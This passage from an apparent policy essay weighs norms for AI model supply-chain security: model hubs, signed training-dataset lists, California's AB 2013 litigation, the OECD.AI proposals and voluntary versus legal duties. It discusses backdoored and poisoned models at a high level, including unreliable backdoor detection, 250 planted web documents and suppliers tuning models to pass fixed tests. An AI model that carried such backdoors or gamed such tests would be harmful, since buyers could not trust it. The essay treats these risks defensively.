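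A forum for models should be more cautious about copying the Forum's membership rules. Anyone who signs the Forum's patent agreement can join a working group, but only issuers and browser makers vote, not website owners or users. Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers represent users' security interests fairly well. A hub may represent the hospital less well, because it also wants people to upload as many models as possible. A forum for models should therefore probably give votes to deployers and independent researchers. It would also need to protect itself under competition law, as the Forum does by opening its in-person meetings with an antitrust statement.

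The likeness fails in several ways:

- **What software can check.** A certificate links a website's name to a cryptographic key, and a browser can verify the link at once. No software can verify that a model has no backdoor. The precedent supports rules about formats, signatures and records, but not rules about behaviour.
- **Expiry.** Certificates run out, so those from a rejected issuer soon disappear. A downloaded model works indefinitely. A loading library could consult an online list of withdrawn models, but the CA/Browser Forum found that such lists work unreliably for certificates, which is one reason it shortened their lives.
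- **The number of suppliers.** In 2023 the Forum had 55 issuers with votes, all with a reputation to protect. Hugging Face hosted about 1.86 million models in July 2025, many of them from volunteers, and someone it bans may be able to return under another name.
- **Other routes to the user.** Nearly everyone reaches websites through a few browsers. Companies that sell access to closed models do not need a hub, and an open-weight developer can publish files on its own site.

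Hubs also have a weaker motive to act than browser makers had. The forged certificates of 2011 put the browser makers' own websites at risk. Hubs have not had a comparable shock, since Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders of July 2026 had altered its public models.

### Six obstacles and possible responses

Companies have become more secretive about their models, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025). Their average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. One practical result of this secrecy is that the hospital's software firm could not complete the G7 list's entries on the original training data. The best response is probably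 for developers to disclose more to some parties than to others. Under the EU's code for general-purpose models, the AI Office receives security reports that the public does not see. A developer could make a similar confidential disclosure about its data and tell buyers which items it was withholding.

The burden on unpaid maintainers is a separate problem, since their security work mostly benefits users. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, many manufacturers may report the same flaw to a maintainer without paying for the time it takes to handle the reports. Registries and hubs can help most by automating the work, as Let's Encrypt did for website owners. Where the work can't be automated, the companies that use a component should pay for it, perhaps through a foundation that also merges duplicate reports.

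It is hard to write a rule against poisoned models because nobody can reliably test for backdoors. A norm that demanded "no backdoors" would reward suppliers for promising something they could not support. A better norm would require a named test, a record of the result and a clear statement of what the test can miss. Suppliers could meet that requirement honestly, and buyers with access to the model could repeat the test.

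The EU's cybersecurity standard for the AI Act is the clearest example of a text that lags behind the technology. A norm could state its basic duty in a short, stable text and leave formats and test methods to an annex that specialists revise every few months. Announcing changes years ahead, as was done with the certificate schedule, gives suppliers time to prepare, and drafters don't have to wait until everyone is ready.

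CISA sensibly avoided overlap in its July 2026 SBOM list by referring readers to the G7 list for AI instead of writing a rival one. The advice on agents is less coordinated, as the various tools for agent identity show. Each new text should state which existing requirements it replaces and which evidence from other schemes it accepts. The groups could do this without merging.

Distrust between states is the hardest obstacle. It was the main reason for the American order against DeepSeek, and rules based on nationality give a Chinese developer no way to comply. Grindal and colleagues argue that governments could not easily have run the certificate system together because they are potential attackers themselves. Kazakhstan's government made people install a certificate that it could use to read their private communications. The best response is to agree on facts that each side can check without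 trusting the other. If Alibaba signed its Qwen models, an American company could confirm that its copy was unaltered without help from any Chinese authority. The signature would not rule out a backdoor that Alibaba itself had planted, so countries would still set their own limits for sensitive uses.

### Four questions and a sample rule

A norm is realistic if the answer to each of these questions is mostly yes:

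1. Can suppliers afford it, including the smallest ones it covers?
2. Can buyers check it?
3. Does it address attacks that occur?
4. Can its host revise it quickly?

Safetensors does well on all four criteria. Publishers can adopt the format with little effort, anyone can see whether a model uses it, it closes a route that attackers have used, and a small team maintains it. A harder case is a rule that every model on a hub must carry a signed list of its training datasets.

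Signing costs little, but making the list may be expensive. A company that trained a model from scratch should know what it used, but it may have to clean up its records and pay lawyers to review them. The volunteer who compressed the hospital's model never had the list and can only copy what the original developer published.

The hospital could verify who signed the list and that nobody had changed it since, but not whether the publisher had left something out, because nobody can reconstruct a complete list of datasets from the weights.

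**Attacks.** The rule would have helped people find the models trained on LAION-5B. That was a case of illegal content rather than an attack, but a search for models trained on a poisoned dataset would work the same way. The list would be less useful if an attacker had planted 250 documents on the open web, because an entry such as "web pages, 2025" also covers billions of harmless pages. The rule would not have helped against the stolen keys in the LiteLLM attacks.

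A hub could revise the form in weeks, and would probably need to, because developers may disagree about whether customers' conversations or text written by another model count as a dataset. Changing the records of models already on the hub would take much longer.

### Who would object, and how to narrow the rule

Commercial developers would object most strongly. California's AB 2013 is a milder version of the rule. According to the IAPP, since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to disclose a high-level summary of their training datasets. xAI sued before the law took effect, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

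A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. xAI's appeal was before the judges on 18 November, and they had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The constitutional claims concern what a state may compel, so they would not protect xAI from a private hub's rule, though xAI could avoid that rule by publishing elsewhere.

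Other developers have complied. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Hattingh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already released their summaries. This suggests that a summary is affordable for a large company, but it gives much less detail than a full list. According to Popular AI, an illustrator may learn from a summary which source a developer used and when it collected the data, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

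Small developers would have a different complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed another California transparency bill, A.B. 412, because it saw the bill as a threat to small developers. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) welcomed the bill's delay. The hub might also object, since it would lose uploads from people who couldn't or wouldn't fill in the form.

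Four changes would make the rule easier to accept:

- **Cover only widely used models.** The duty could begin when a model passes 1,000 downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues found 16,661 repositories at roughly that level in March 2025, equal to about 1% of the models on Hugging Face that July.
- **Ask each publisher only about its own step.** The volunteer would name the parent model and record the compression settings. The software firm would name the data it used for fine-tuning.
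- **Allow secrets, but make them visible.** Publishers would name the public datasets they used, with a version or hash where possible. They would describe private data in general terms and mark each missing item as withheld or unknown.
- **Let the hub do the signing.** It could generate the record from a short form and sign it at upload, so that volunteers would not have to manage keys. Large publishers could add their own signatures.

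Most publishers could afford to follow the narrowed rule, and a hub could automatically check that each record has a valid signature and names a real parent model. These checks would still miss false entries and deliberate omissions. The volunteer's copy might also have too few downloads for the rule to cover it, and the hospital would then have to ask its software firm for the same record.

People who want more disclosure would object to these concessions. In the appeal over the California law, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control information the public needs about how AI systems work. The narrowed rule would do little to change that if companies usually answered "withheld". The hub could publish the share of entries each company withholds and tighten the rule on announced dates, as the browsers did with certificates. Starting with a weak rule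 seems better than requiring a full list from the start, which the largest developers would refuse to provide and volunteers would be unable to produce.

### The OECD.AI article's four proposals

In May 2026 OECD.AI, the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), published *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*. The article proposes four ways for countries to pool their work on prompt injection, insecure AI agents and poisoned models. It gives its authors' views rather than the OECD's official position.

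**Shared tests** are the most useful of the four, because buyers cannot compare suppliers that each choose their own test. The article recommends testing against attacks that adapt to a model's defences. Otherwise, suppliers can prepare a model to pass a fixed public test without making it much safer. The article calls current methods for detecting poisoning promising but "not yet reliable across all models and deployment settings". Testing scanners on a shared collection of poisoned and clean models could show how well they work before anyone makes scans compulsory.

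Better information channels are needed because flaws in AI often do not fit existing disclosure procedures. However, the article does not address the reasons companies stay silent, such as fear of lawsuits and lost customers. FLARE-AI and the Frontier Model Forum's exchange already do parts of this work. Connecting them and including the suppliers they leave out would probably achieve more than creating a new channel.

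**Common reference points** for secure design would cover likely threats, risk management and the protection of components such as model weights. CoSAI, ETSI and NIST already write about much of this, so another full framework would add to the overlap. The proposal would help if it produced a short guide to which existing text to use for each purpose.

**Public-private dialogue** is the easiest proposal to accept but the least likely to change much by itself. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *AI in Cyber*, from an industry coalition, also argues for involving governments, companies, academics and users. Consultation fatigue is already a problem, and participants would have more reason to attend if each meeting had to settle something specific, such as whether the sample rule should cover text generated by other models.

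The article recommends that the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which is now part of the OECD, lead the work. Both are reasonable hosts for shared tests, because their members have government AI institutes that could run the tests. They are less suited to hosting rules about files on model hubs, because they can't enforce such rules and China isn't a member of either.

### Voluntary norms or law first

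Some respondents to the British consultation wanted the code's requirements made mandatory immediately. The record of earlier voluntary commitments gives them some support. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence on each. The companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% on protecting weights, where 11 scored zero. The White House had not set up a system to monitor compliance.

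The scores measure only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The low score does not prove that their security was poor, because companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, and some of the 16 mostly do not develop models. It does mean that outsiders could not tell whether most companies had kept their promise, which makes the promise of little use to a buyer.

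Law can also change what happens inside a company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on making AI fair, safe or transparent. These workers often used existing laws to win money and support from their managers, and even laws not yet in effect could help. But they complained that some rules were too vague to apply. According to the review, such rules can lead to "symbolic compliance", in which a company produces the right documents and carries on as before. The review is only indirect evidence here because it covers responsible AI in general rather than security in particular, and most of the studies do not focus on generative AI.

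Wan reports that companies that signed the EU's code for general-purpose models have above-average transparency scores. The code is voluntary but backed by law, so this fits the argument that law helps. More open companies may also have been more willing to sign.

The AI Act's history is the main argument against putting law first. The EU set duties for high-risk systems before the standards existed, then had to postpone the duties. Some companies will have prepared for rules that did not arrive on time, and buyers still lack the protection. The certificate rules became binding in practice without a general law because browsers could reject anyone who broke them. This works only where a few companies control access to users. A model hub has some of this power over open-weight models, but nobody has it over the contract between a hospital and a company that sells a closed model.

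Whether law or voluntary practice should come first therefore depends on the duty. Law can come first where a duty is simple and needs no new technical standard, such as telling customers about a breach or recording a model's origin. The Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach by applying its reporting duty 15 months before its main product rules. A legal duty to keep models free of backdoors would be premature, because companies could comply only in their paperwork. Voluntary trials of backdoor tests should come first.

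Those trials need firmer terms than the White House commitments had. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify what counts as fulfilling it and which part of the supply chain it covers. They also suggest that after, say, six months, companies report publicly on what they have done. Legislators could then see which suppliers had met their commitments before deciding whether to compel the others.
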